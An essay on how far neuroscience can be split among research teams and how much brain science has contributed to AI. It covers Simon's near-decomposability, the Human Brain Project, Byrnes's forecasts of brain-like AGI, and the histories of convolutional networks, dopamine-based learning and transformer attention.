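Herbert Simon's parable of two watchmakers, in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), helps to answer this question. Hora and Tempus make equally fine watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers keep phoning them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds stable pieces of ten parts each, joins ten of those into a larger piece, and joins ten larger pieces into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only his work on the piece he is assembling.

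Let *p* be the chance that the phone rings while a watchmaker is adding a part, and let *q* = 1 − *p*. To finish a piece made of *n* parts, he has to add on average

(1 − *qⁿ*) / (*p* × *qⁿ*)

parts, including those he loses. With Simon's value of *p* = 0.01, the results are:

| | Tempus | Hora |
|---|---|---|
| Parts he must join without interruption | 1,000 | 10 |
| Chance of managing it in one attempt | 0.004% | 90% |
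| Pieces he must complete for each watch | 1 | 111 |
| Average number of parts he adds for each watch | 2.3 million | 1,170 |

At one part a minute, Hora finishes a watch in about 20 hours of work, while Tempus needs more than four years. Tempus takes about 2,000 times as long by this formula. Simon used a rougher method and got 4,000.

Simon's main purpose was to explain evolution. Complex things appear much sooner if they can form from parts that are already stable, so he expected most complex things in nature to consist of parts within parts. He thought problem solving works in a similar way. Suppose a safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. A burglar who tries combinations blindly will need on average about 50 billion billion attempts, but only about 500 if each dial clicks at its correct setting.

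The safe example also shows when a group can usefully divide its work. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, ten burglars can take one dial each, and none of them needs to know what the others have found. Without the clicks, they can only divide up the combinations to try, which makes the search ten times faster but still far too slow. Researchers who divide up the study of the brain therefore need some way to tell that one part of their answer is right before they have the rest.

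### Systems that almost come apart

Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within groups and only weakly between them. His example was a building with well-insulated outer walls, fairly good insulation between rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, each room evens out within hours, almost regardless of the other rooms, while the whole building takes days. Once a room has evened out, the people next door need only one thermometer reading from it.

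Researchers have far fewer interactions to study when a system's parts form groups that are mostly independent. In a system of 1,000 parts, 499,500 pairs might interact. If the parts form ten groups of 100, and each group affects the others only through its overall state, there are 4,950 pairs to study inside each group and 45 links between groups, or 49,545 in all. Ten teams could each study one group.

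Engineers design their products this way, with parts that can be understood mostly on their own. A Boeing 747 has about six million parts, and a modern AI chip has tens of billions of transistors. Nobody fully understands either. But the people who design an engine need to know only a few things about the wing, such as where the engine attaches and how much weight the wing can carry. A programmer needs to know which instructions a processor accepts, but can ignore the transistors. MIT has assigned Simon's paper in a course on computer systems. In *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, Saltzer (1996) asked students why the course included a paper on biology and sociology.

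When a group divides knowledge among its members, it can fail to understand how the parts work together. Boeing gave its 737 MAX larger engines, which changed how the aircraft handled, and added software that could push the nose down to compensate. The pilots' manual did not mention the software, which relied on a single sensor at a time. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. An international review found that Boeing had not assessed the software as a complete, integrated function in its certification documents. Specialists understood the engines, the sensor and the software, but some people who needed to know how these would act together did not.

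A group can build something that no member understands if someone understands each part, people can briefly describe how the parts affect one another, and the group can test the whole. Aircraft designers choose where one part ends and another begins, but neuroscientists have to find out where the brain divides into parts, if it does.

### Whether the brain divides

A case of brain damage gives some evidence that the brain has separate systems for remembering events and for learning skills. In 1953 a surgeon treated Henry Molaison's epilepsy by removing much of the hippocampus from both sides of his brain. Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events, but he did as well as before on intelligence tests. He also learned to trace a star that he could see only in a mirror, although he never remembered practising.

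The cortex's wiring looks nearly decomposable in some respects. Nikola Markov, Henry Kennedy and colleagues traced connections in macaque monkeys and reported in 2011 that about 80 per cent of the neurons sending signals to a small patch of cortex lie in the same area as the patch. But in 2014 they found that about two thirds of the possible connections between the areas they studied exist, though many are very weak.

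A weak connection can also matter a great deal. In a cat's visual cortex, fibres carrying signals from the eyes by way of the thalamus supply less than a tenth of the excitatory synapses in the main input layer, yet the cat depends on them to see. Simon himself noted that nerve cells, like telephone wires, allow strong and specific interactions over long distances, so neighbouring parts don't necessarily belong to the same subsystem. He warned that we may be largely unable to understand a complex system that doesn't divide into parts within parts. In his introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, Paul Cilliers recalls that the idea of hierarchy "came under pressure" when researchers began to apply complexity theory to organisations.

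Hayek thought the mind doesn't divide into separate parts. He cited Karl Lashley, who had found in the 1920s that the more of a rat's cortex he removed, the worse it ran mazes, largely regardless of which part he removed. But a rat uses sight, touch and smell in a maze, so damage almost anywhere might take away something useful. Recordings published in 2025 support Hayek a little more. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of many research groups, recorded more than 600,000 neurons in mice making simple decisions and found signals related to the coming movement almost everywhere in the brain.

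Brain regions can still be separable when one signal reaches all of them. Simon allowed for this in his account of an economy, where the price of a product depends mainly on a few other prices and some overall measures, such as the average price level. A signal that the animal is about to move could affect brain regions much as the average price level affects individual prices.

Hayek also argued that each mental event gets its character from its relations to all the others, so nobody can fully explain one without explaining the whole mind. This may well be true of what an adult has learned, but a builder who wants only the brain's learning procedure needs only that procedure to divide into parts that different people can understand. Nobody knows the cortex's learning procedure well enough to say whether it does.

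### Organising the work

A research group has to be nearly decomposable too. Simon pointed out that a person can carry on only one conversation at a time. A project with 500 members contains 124,750 pairs of people who might need to talk, so it has to split into teams that mostly talk among themselves. This works well if the problem divides along the same lines, but otherwise important interactions will be outside any one team's work, as they were at Boeing.

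Data collection is usually easy to divide among groups. The International Brain Laboratory trained mice on the same task with the same equipment in 12 laboratories, so each could record from its share of the brain and pool the results. The Human Genome Project, which finished in 2003, was even easier to divide, because nobody has to know the sequence of one chromosome to read another.

Inventing a theory is much harder to divide among many people. An essay in Inference about large neuroscience projects uses an example from the philosopher Carl Hempel. Wood usually floats and iron usually sinks, but a waterlogged coffin sinks and a hollow metal ball floats. A thousand people could spend years recording which objects float, but to explain the results, someone would have to think of comparing an object's weight with that of the same volume of water. Everyone else could then use the idea.

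### The Human Brain Project

The Human Brain Project, funded by the European Union, was a large test of what scale can achieve without an agreed theory. It began in October 2013 under the neuroscientist Henry Markram and ended in September 2023. It aimed to understand the human brain by modelling it in a computer, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. Upworthy Science's *How the Human Brain Project Built a Mind of its Own* describes the goal as a simulation of the entire brain by 2023. In its own 2012 summary, the project more cautiously promised to "lay the technical foundation" for a new kind of computer-based brain research.

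The Human Brain Project's funding totaled €607 million, including contributions from partners, and the project involved more than 500 researchers at 155 institutions in 19 countries, according to its *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*. More than €400 million of the funding came from the EU, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Final Human Brain Project Summit* (2023). Upworthy Science puts the funding at about a billion euros, which is close to the original plan.

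In July 2014, more than 150 scientists sent an open letter to the European Commission after the project's leaders dropped a division for cognitive neuroscience (the study of how brains produce thought and behaviour) from the core plan. Hundreds more signed later. They complained that the project was too narrow and badly governed, and they threatened to boycott it. The theoretical neuroscientist Peter Dayan called the aim of a large-scale simulation "radically premature". In 2015, mediators agreed with much of the criticism. The project then changed its leadership and focused more on building tools for other researchers.

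The Human Brain Project never simulated a whole human brain. It did produce about 3,000 papers and 160 free digital tools, according to its scientific director, Katrin Amunts, in Helmholtz's *Human Brain Project*. EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* says that outside reviewers praised its brain atlases, simulation software and work on brain-inspired computer chips. EBRAINS, as the project's successor, had reason to publicise the praise, but researchers do use the tools.

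Most of these successes were jobs that divide easily. Different teams can map different regions of an atlas, and a programmer can finish one tool without waiting for the others. Nobody could divide up the work of explaining how the cortex learns, because nobody knew what the parts of the explanation were. The project's failure is good evidence that money and staff can't replace a theory. It is weak evidence about whether anyone can find one, because this is only one project and it was badly managed for its first few years. Its leaders also tried to build a brain up from biological detail, which is closer to emulation than to what Byrnes proposes.

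### A small team with a simple idea

Byrnes expects nearly the opposite kind of project to succeed. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he defends much of an older scenario in which a small team with little computing power suddenly produces a machine far more intelligent than people. The scenario is associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. Byrnes thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered and today's language models lack. He cites as evidence the human cortex, which he describes as 100 million repeating units that all run more or less the same learning algorithm.

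He guesses that once a program based on this core does something clearly relevant to human-level AI, it will take only 0 to 30 person-years of further work to reach superintelligence, meaning a machine that can work things out much better and faster than people in nearly every subject. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years in two years. The Human Brain Project's 500 researchers could have done up to 5,000 over its ten years, if all had worked full-time.

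Byrnes's figure leaves out most of the discovery, though. He says that most of the work lies in reaching the starting point, and that researchers have already spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand the cortex without success. He expects progress to come from many people who experiment with small models and publish their papers and code. He thinks that once someone understands the cortex in outline, about 100,000 existing neuroscience papers will quickly supply the missing details. So even his small team would depend on a large community, most of whose members wouldn't know which of their findings mattered.

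In the comments on *Foom and Doom 1*, a commenter called Ryan objects that a simple core can still take a long time to develop. He thinks a 30-page guide could convey most of what makes modern language models work, but researchers needed many years to work it out. He expects a weak version of any new method to come first, and to run on huge computers well before anyone gets it working on a small one. The history of language models fits his view. Eight people wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind most of these models, but thousands have since worked on making such models useful.

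Byrnes and his critics also disagree about whether researchers would see useful results before they had worked out the brain's whole algorithm. One commenter argues that evolution works in small steps, so the algorithm must consist of many innovations that were each useful when they appeared. If so, researchers who recover some of them should see partial results. Another commenter replies that engineers developed the steam engine gradually from cruder machines, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may get nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Byrnes likewise expects a brain-like program to do little that language models can't until it is almost finished.

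Research on flies gives some support to the more optimistic commenter, since it explained the fly's compass and how the fly learns to avoid smells without explaining the rest of its brain. But those are small circuits with well-defined jobs. For the cortex, Byrnes counts dozens of competing theories and says that the simulations based on them are toys with no practical use. We would expect this if researchers had found hardly any of what a working simulation needs, but also if they had found most of it and simulations became useful only once the last piece was in place.

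## What brain science has given to AI, and who is trying now

Engineers have borrowed from partial accounts of the brain since 1943, though they have never had a complete account of any brain. People who want AI to learn more from neuroscience usually cite the same few successes. Dates help check whether those successes came from neuroscience, because an idea can't have come from a later discovery.

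| Idea | In brain research | In machines |
|---|---|---|
| Networks of simple neurons that learn by changing their connections | Hebb's theory of learning at synapses, 1949 | McCulloch and Pitts's model neuron, 1943; Rosenblatt's perceptron, 1958 |
| Convolutional networks | Hubel and Wiesel's recordings from the visual cortex, 1959 onwards | Fukushima's neocognitron, 1980; LeCun's digit reader, 1989 |
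| Temporal-difference learning | A match with dopamine neurons, mid-1990s | Sutton's algorithm, 1988, with a forerunner in 1959 |
| Replay of stored experience | Reactivation in the hippocampus of sleeping rats, 1994 | Lin's experience replay, 1992; DeepMind's Atari player, 2013 |

For temporal-difference learning and replay, engineers had the method before neuroscientists published the best-known evidence that brains do something similar.

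### Model neurons and the visual cortex

Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a logician, described a neuron as a unit that adds up its inputs and fires if the total passes a threshold. They kept the all-or-nothing pulse and the difference between excitation and inhibition, but ignored nearly everything else about real neurons. According to The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, John von Neumann's 49-page 1945 design for the modern digital computer cited only one other work, McCulloch and Pitts's paper.

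The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt added learning in 1958 with the perceptron, which used examples to adjust the strengths of its connections. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* credits the influence of neuroscientists such as Donald Hebb, who had proposed that brains learn at their synapses.

A single unit of this kind can't do some very simple tasks. Suppose it has two inputs with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, fires when the total exceeds a threshold *θ*, and should fire only when exactly one input is on. It must not fire when both are off, so *θ* can't be negative. It must fire for either input alone, so both weights must exceed *θ*. But then *w*₁ + *w*₂ exceeds 2*θ*, which is at least *θ*, so the unit also fires when both inputs are on.

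Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert publicised such limits in 1969, and interest in neural networks collapsed for years. Extra layers overcome these limits, but only if someone can work out how much each weight in the earlier layers contributed to the error. Researchers do this with backpropagation, an application of calculus that David Rumelhart and colleagues popularised in 1986. Backpropagation fits the brain badly because, as Etter (2025) explains in *The brain as a blueprint*, it sends error signals backwards through connections that exactly match the forward ones, while real synapses generally carry signals in one direction.

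AI took a crude model of the neuron and the idea of learning by changing connections from brain science, but the method that made large networks work came from mathematics. Statisticians would probably have arrived at the single artificial neuron anyway, since Ronald Fisher was already classifying flowers by weighted sums of their measurements in 1936. It is harder to believe that anyone would have connected thousands of these units and expected intelligence without the example of the brain. The idea of doing so is probably neuroscience's largest contribution to AI, and today's language models still store what they have learned in the weights of such connections.

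The convolutional network is the best-known example of brain science contributing to AI. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in a cat's visual cortex that respond to a pattern of light in one small part of the scene, and others that still respond when the pattern shifts slightly. The engineer Kunihiko Fukushima built the neocognitron, a network that alternates layers of units similar to these two kinds of cell. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train a related network to read handwritten digits.

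Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, went back to the original recordings to test this history. A convolutional network uses shifted copies of the same detector across the whole image, but Hubel and Wiesel's first study had already shown that real cells differ from one another. Their receptive fields, the patches of the scene they respond to, varied in shape and ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across. Of the cells tested with both eyes, 36 responded to only one eye and nine to either. Hubel and Wiesel later reported that receptive fields are larger farther from the centre of gaze.

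The unrealistic assumption turned out to be very useful because it reduces the number of weights a network needs. A detector covering 5 by 5 pixels fits into a 28-by-28 image in 576 positions. Separate detectors for each position would need 576 × 25 = 14,400 weights, while copies of one detector share the same 25. Gershman concludes that convolutional networks contradicted the biology from the beginning and benefited from it.

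That is a good objection to the claim that these networks succeed because they closely resemble the brain, but a weaker one to building from operating principles, because Fukushima kept the general scheme and dropped the variation between cells, much as Byrnes recommends. Engineers would probably have invented convolutional networks without Hubel and Wiesel, though perhaps years later. *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition* gives part of the credit to signal processing and optimisation methods, and in the 1960s programmers were already sliding small filters over pictures to find edges.

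### Dopamine and replay

Temporal-difference learning lets a program learn from a reward that arrives late. The program keeps an estimate *V* of how much reward to expect from each situation. After every step it computes a prediction error:

*δ* = *r* + *V*(next situation) − *V*(current situation)

Here *r* is any reward that has just arrived. (The full version also discounts distant rewards.) The program then raises its estimate for the current situation a little if *δ* is positive, and lowers it a little if *δ* is negative. Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times, and juice, a reward of 1, always follows it.

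| Event | *δ* before learning | *δ* after learning |
|---|---|---|
| The light comes on | 0 | 1 |
| The juice arrives | 1 | 0 |
| The juice fails to arrive | 0 | −1 |

Wolfram Schultz's recordings from monkeys showed almost this pattern. Neurons that release dopamine fired when a monkey received juice unexpectedly. Once the monkey had learned that a light signaled juice, they fired at the light instead, and they paused if the juice did not come. Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague described the match in 1997.

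By then the algorithm was almost a decade old. *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2015) makes the same point about the order of events. Sutton and his colleague Andrew Barto did want to explain how animals learn to associate a signal with a reward. Gershman compares what they published on this in 1981 and in 1990. They had largely the same experimental data for both, but only the second publication used temporal-difference learning. He argues that if the data had been enough to suggest the algorithm, they should have found it in 1981. Between the two publications, they had worked out what problem a learner has to solve.

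This is a fair test of whether the data led directly to the algorithm, but it can't show that Sutton and Barto would have worked on the problem without an interest in animals. Other people might have, since Arthur Samuel's checkers program used a related method in 1959. Temporal-difference learning therefore took something from psychology and hardly anything from the study of neurons.

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), DeepMind combined reinforcement learning with a convolutional network and a memory of past play. The program learned seven video games from screen images, beating earlier programs on six of them and a human expert on three. It stored its latest million frames and trained on random samples from them. Successive frames are nearly identical, so a network that trains on them in order tends to overreact to whatever is happening at the moment. Random sampling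 avoids this and also lets the program learn from each experience many times.

Marblestone, in Asterisk, describes the system as partly an echo of learning from dopamine and of hippocampal replay, in which the brain rehearses past experience. The resemblance was not a coincidence, because DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, had studied the hippocampus as a neuroscientist. But the 2013 paper took replay from Long-Ji Lin, who had introduced it in 1992 so that a learning program could reuse experience that was hard to collect. Researchers had reported weaker evidence of replay in rats in 1989, but the best-known evidence came in 1994, when Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton found that hippocampal cells that had fired together while a rat explored also tended to fire together while it slept. Later studies showed that rats often replay whole routes in order and at high speed, whereas the Atari program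 drew single moments at random. Neuroscience may have encouraged DeepMind to use replay, but the method didn't depend on neuroscience.

Gershman concludes from this history that researchers need a theory before they can recognise a principle in brain recordings. Many of these theories came from outside biology, such as information theory, which engineers developed while studying communication. He suggests using neuroscience as a check. If engineers propose an algorithm and neuroscientists then find it in the brain, it is probably worth pursuing.

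That would still be useful to Byrnes's kind of builder, because it doesn't matter to her whether an engineer or a biologist first thought of the right algorithm. But she would have a problem if the brain uses some principles that no engineer has thought of, because on Gershman's account, neuroscientists would have trouble recognising those in their data.

### The transformer, and attempts to count

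The transformer design behind today's language models owes little to the brain. Before 2017, many researchers expected recurrent networks to be the best way to handle language. These networks take in one word at a time and carry a memory forward in their activity, somewhat as brains do. A transformer receives a whole stretch of text at once, with each word tagged by its position. The Transmitter points out that a transformer has no internal sense of time, so a chatbot can't wait ten seconds before answering unless it uses another program as a clock.

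Its "attention" also has little in common with what psychologists mean by the word. In most artificial networks, a learned weight multiplies a unit's activity. A transformer also multiplies activities by each other to decide how much word *i* should draw on word *j*:

score = (*Q* *x*ᵢ) · (*K* *x*ⱼ)

*Q* and *K* are learned weights, and *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ are the network's current descriptions of the two words, so both bracketed terms change with every new sentence. The Transmitter calls this operation awkward, at best, for neurons to carry out.

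The immediate source of transformer attention was machine translation. Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues added attention to a translation program in 2014 because the program struggled to compress a long sentence into one fixed list of numbers. Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) claim that transformer attention mirrors mechanisms in the cortex, but a resemblance noticed afterwards can't show where an idea came from.

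Histories written by enthusiasts tend to credit the brain too readily for ideas in AI. For example, both of The Transmitter's essays list "dropout" among the ideas that AI took from neuroscience. Dropout switches off random units during training so that no unit relies too heavily on particular others. But the 2014 paper by Nitish Srivastava, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues that describes the method in detail compares it to sexual reproduction, in which each gene has to function alongside a changing mix of other genes.

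Citations are a less selective measure. Frank, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research*, traced which fields AI papers have cited since 1950. Early AI researchers cited philosophy heavily, while modern ones cite mathematics and computer science most. Frank and colleagues also describe a "diminishing reliance on psychology and cognitive science". *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience* (2025) examined AI's influence on neuroscience and found that AI-related papers in neuroscience generally did not spread far across the field, although some AI ideas spread quickly in particular periods.

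These counts probably understate how much AI has drawn on older brain research, because someone who uses a convolutional network today cites other computer scientists and has no reason to cite Hubel and Wiesel. But they suggest that AI researchers have been taking few new ideas from the study of minds. *How far is brain-inspired artificial intelligence away from brain?* says one reason is that early models that stuck closely to biology performed badly, so engineers turned to mathematics. The machine-learning researcher Zhi-Hua Zhou says in *Inspired, but not mimicking* that neuroscience can mostly offer "directional inspirations", meaning hints about what to try. Etter is more favourable and thinks most breakthroughs in AI drew somewhat on the brain, but he acknowledges a long history of failed attempts.

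### Marblestone's case for training signals

Marblestone accepts much of this history, but he still thinks neuroscience can help AI researchers choose training signals. He thinks they have neglected these signals while mastering architectures and learning rules.

In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes illustrates why these signals matter with MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to play games at a superhuman level. If a programmer set its reward permanently to zero, it would keep making random moves forever, however good its learning rule was.

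The problem was harder to solve through evolution. Survival and reproduction are useless as rewards for a young animal, because by the time it had failed at either, it would be dead or too old to reproduce. Marblestone argues in Asterisk that animals therefore evolved many intermediate rewards, for things like play, exploration and attention to faces.

His best evidence comes from songbirds. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises thousands of times. Dopamine neurons in its brain signal whether each note came out closer to the memorised song or further from it. The brain computes this reward from a learned memory rather than receiving it from the outside world. When the bird sings to a potential mate, which is a bad time to practise, the same circuits suppress the error signals, so it performs the song without changing it.

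Fruit flies provide simpler evidence that dopamine signals more than a single overall reward. They have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each of which sends signals to its own part of the mushroom body, where flies learn about smells. A single reward signal would not need so many kinds.

Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman showed in 2012 how an innate signal could teach a more complicated concept. Their program began with a detector for events in which one thing makes another move. The program used it to label the things that caused movement, which were usually hands. It could then learn which way a person was looking, because people tend to look at what their hands are doing. A genome could plausibly specify the first detector, but not easily what a hand looks like from every angle.

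This is good evidence that brains use elaborate training signals, but it doesn't show that general intelligence requires them. A bird's reward for accurate singing helps it learn one skill. Much of Marblestone's interest is in making AI safe, and he hopes researchers can use the circuits that make people care about one another as a guide to designing a reward for a machine. Such a reward could be very valuable without making the machine any more capable.

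Marblestone's claim that AI has largely mastered learning rules is also open to dispute, even among people who share his picture of the brain. Byrnes says the brain runs a "yet-to-be-invented" form of reinforcement learning in which the learner builds a model of the world and plans with it. If he is right, better training signals for today's networks would not be enough. Etter's survey gives Marblestone some support. Researchers have tried several rules that fit the brain better than backpropagation does, such as sending errors back through fixed random connections. Some come close to backpropagation's accuracy at recognising images, but backpropagation is still the standard. Its success on tasks that engineers already train networks to do doesn't show whether the brain's own, unknown rule would learn from less data.

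Marblestone himself describes the main reply to his argument. Many AI researchers think a large enough language model might store so much knowledge that it wouldn't need to keep learning or have a separate model of the world built into its design. In that case, he says, Byrnes's account of the brain would be of little use in making AI safe.

Recent progress partly supports each side. Developers have greatly improved language models by rewarding correct answers in mathematics and programming, so the choice of training signal clearly matters, but they found those rewards without help from neuroscience. Marblestone's proposal would be most useful for work that nobody can judge as right or wrong for years, such as building a company. So far he has offered a research programme for this rather than a method. He expects that refining and testing Byrnes's theory would take very large brain-mapping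 projects and more than a few years.

### Programmes in 2025 and 2026

Vicarious, a company in San Francisco, published the most explicit method for turning brain findings into software. Its paper *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense* (George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli, 2020) recommends looking for features of the brain that both reflect a fact about the world and help a program learn. For example, some columns in the visual cortex respond mainly to outlines, and others to patches of surface. In the world, an object's shape and its surface can vary independently, so a program that treats them separately can describe every combination of 100 shapes and 100 surfaces with 200 descriptions instead of 10,000.

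Vicarious built seven such features into a vision program, including sideways connections that help to follow a contour. In 2017 the company reported that the program could solve the distorted-text puzzles that websites used for keeping out bots. On a test of reading text in photographs, the program beat a deep network that had trained on about 300 times as much data. People who study the brain hope to get this kind of measured gain in data efficiency from it. The task was narrow, though, and Vicarious had not built a general intelligence when Alphabet, Google's parent company, bought it in 2022.

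The Thousand Brains Project is testing Hawkins's theory that each cortical column learns its own models of objects. His company, Numenta, launched the project in 2024 with about $2.7 million from the Gates Foundation, and the project became a separate non-profit the next year. Its open-source program, Monty, is named after Mountcastle. Each of Monty's modules receives input from a small sensor that moves over an object. The module records the features the sensor detects and their locations on the object, and several modules can vote on what the object is.

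In 2025 Niels Leadholm, Viviane Clay and colleagues tested Monty on 77 simulated household objects. It could identify an object and its orientation, and learn new objects without forgetting old ones. They reported that it needed much less computation to learn than standard deep networks. These are real advantages, but recognising objects is a much smaller problem than planning or language, and the researchers have yet to show that the same modules can do either.

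The Astera Institute, a private foundation in California, employs Byrnes, who works on the theory and safety of brain-like AGI rather than on software. It has also backed Obelisk, a laboratory that aims to build brain-inspired general AI. Funding both theory and software makes sense if Byrnes is right that a few missing ideas are the main obstacle, but the theory has not yet led to a program that shows anything like general intelligence.

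A broader academic effort is called NeuroAI. After their workshop in August 2025, Fellous and colleagues proposed work that is still mostly at the planning stage. They called for realistic simulated bodies and worlds, experiments on animals from simple invertebrates to vertebrates, collaborations on the scale of those in particle physics, and AI that can keep learning. People update their memories every day, largely during sleep, with little damage to older ones, but attempts to make language models learn continually have tended to degrade what they had already learned.

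They also hypothesise that a machine needs a body to become generally intelligent, although a body would not be enough. One of their reasons is that every agreed example of general intelligence has a body. That is weak evidence, since every agreed example is also made of living cells. Byrnes doubts that a whole body is needed, so the NeuroAI programme would spend much more of its budget on robots and simulated worlds than his would.

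Some brain-inspired work aims only to use less electricity. Researchers have built chips that communicate in brief pulses, as neurons do, and need far less energy for some tasks. Gershman thinks biology is a useful guide for saving energy, even though AI can progress without it. When Harvard set up the Kempner Institute to study natural and artificial intelligence, he suggested limiting its computers to the power a brain uses, but the directors did not take his advice.

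### Forecasts for this route

When Byrnes began his series in 2022, he argued only that brain-like AGI was plausible within the next few decades, and he gave no probabilities. In the revised version, he expects a superintelligent form of it in 5 to 25 years, but says it could come sooner or later than that. His forecast is an informed guess based on his view that the cortex learns from scratch and that people already half understand how.

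He was arguing against an opinion he describes as fairly common among neuroscientists, that the brain is so complicated that brain-like AGI must be hundreds of years away. Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between explaining a whole brain and learning enough to build a mind. Neither side can cite a measurement of how fast researchers have been discovering the brain's operating principles.

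In about 80 years, only two of the four famous ideas clearly went from brain science to AI. This rough rate is discouraging, but it may change in the next few decades, because most of the instruments for mapping circuits or observing synapses change during learning are recent.

The most optimistic date came from Kurzweil and others, who suggested that researchers could reverse-engineer the brain by about 2030. Muehlhauser suspected in 2015 that "approximately zero neuroscientists" believed this. Only small pieces of any mammal's brain have been mapped so far, so a detailed account of the human brain by then looks extremely unlikely, though Byrnes's forecast doesn't depend on one.

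Few published estimates compare the odds of different routes to human-level AI. The closest is a 2012–2013 survey in which Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked 170 people, many of them AI researchers, which approaches might contribute most to it, allowing more than one answer. About 42 per cent chose algorithms from computational neuroscience, 40 per cent chose artificial neural networks and 29 per cent chose whole brain emulation. None of the respondents from a list of the most-cited AI scientists chose emulation. The percentages show how many respondents thought an approach was promising, not how likely it is to succeed, and the survey was done years before the transformer existed.

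Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to arrive before brain emulation, because a builder can leave out details that an emulator must capture. That is a good reason if the brain's operating principles are simple enough to find. If they aren't, emulation might come first, since scanning can improve steadily before anyone discovers those principles, although emulation would take more than scans.
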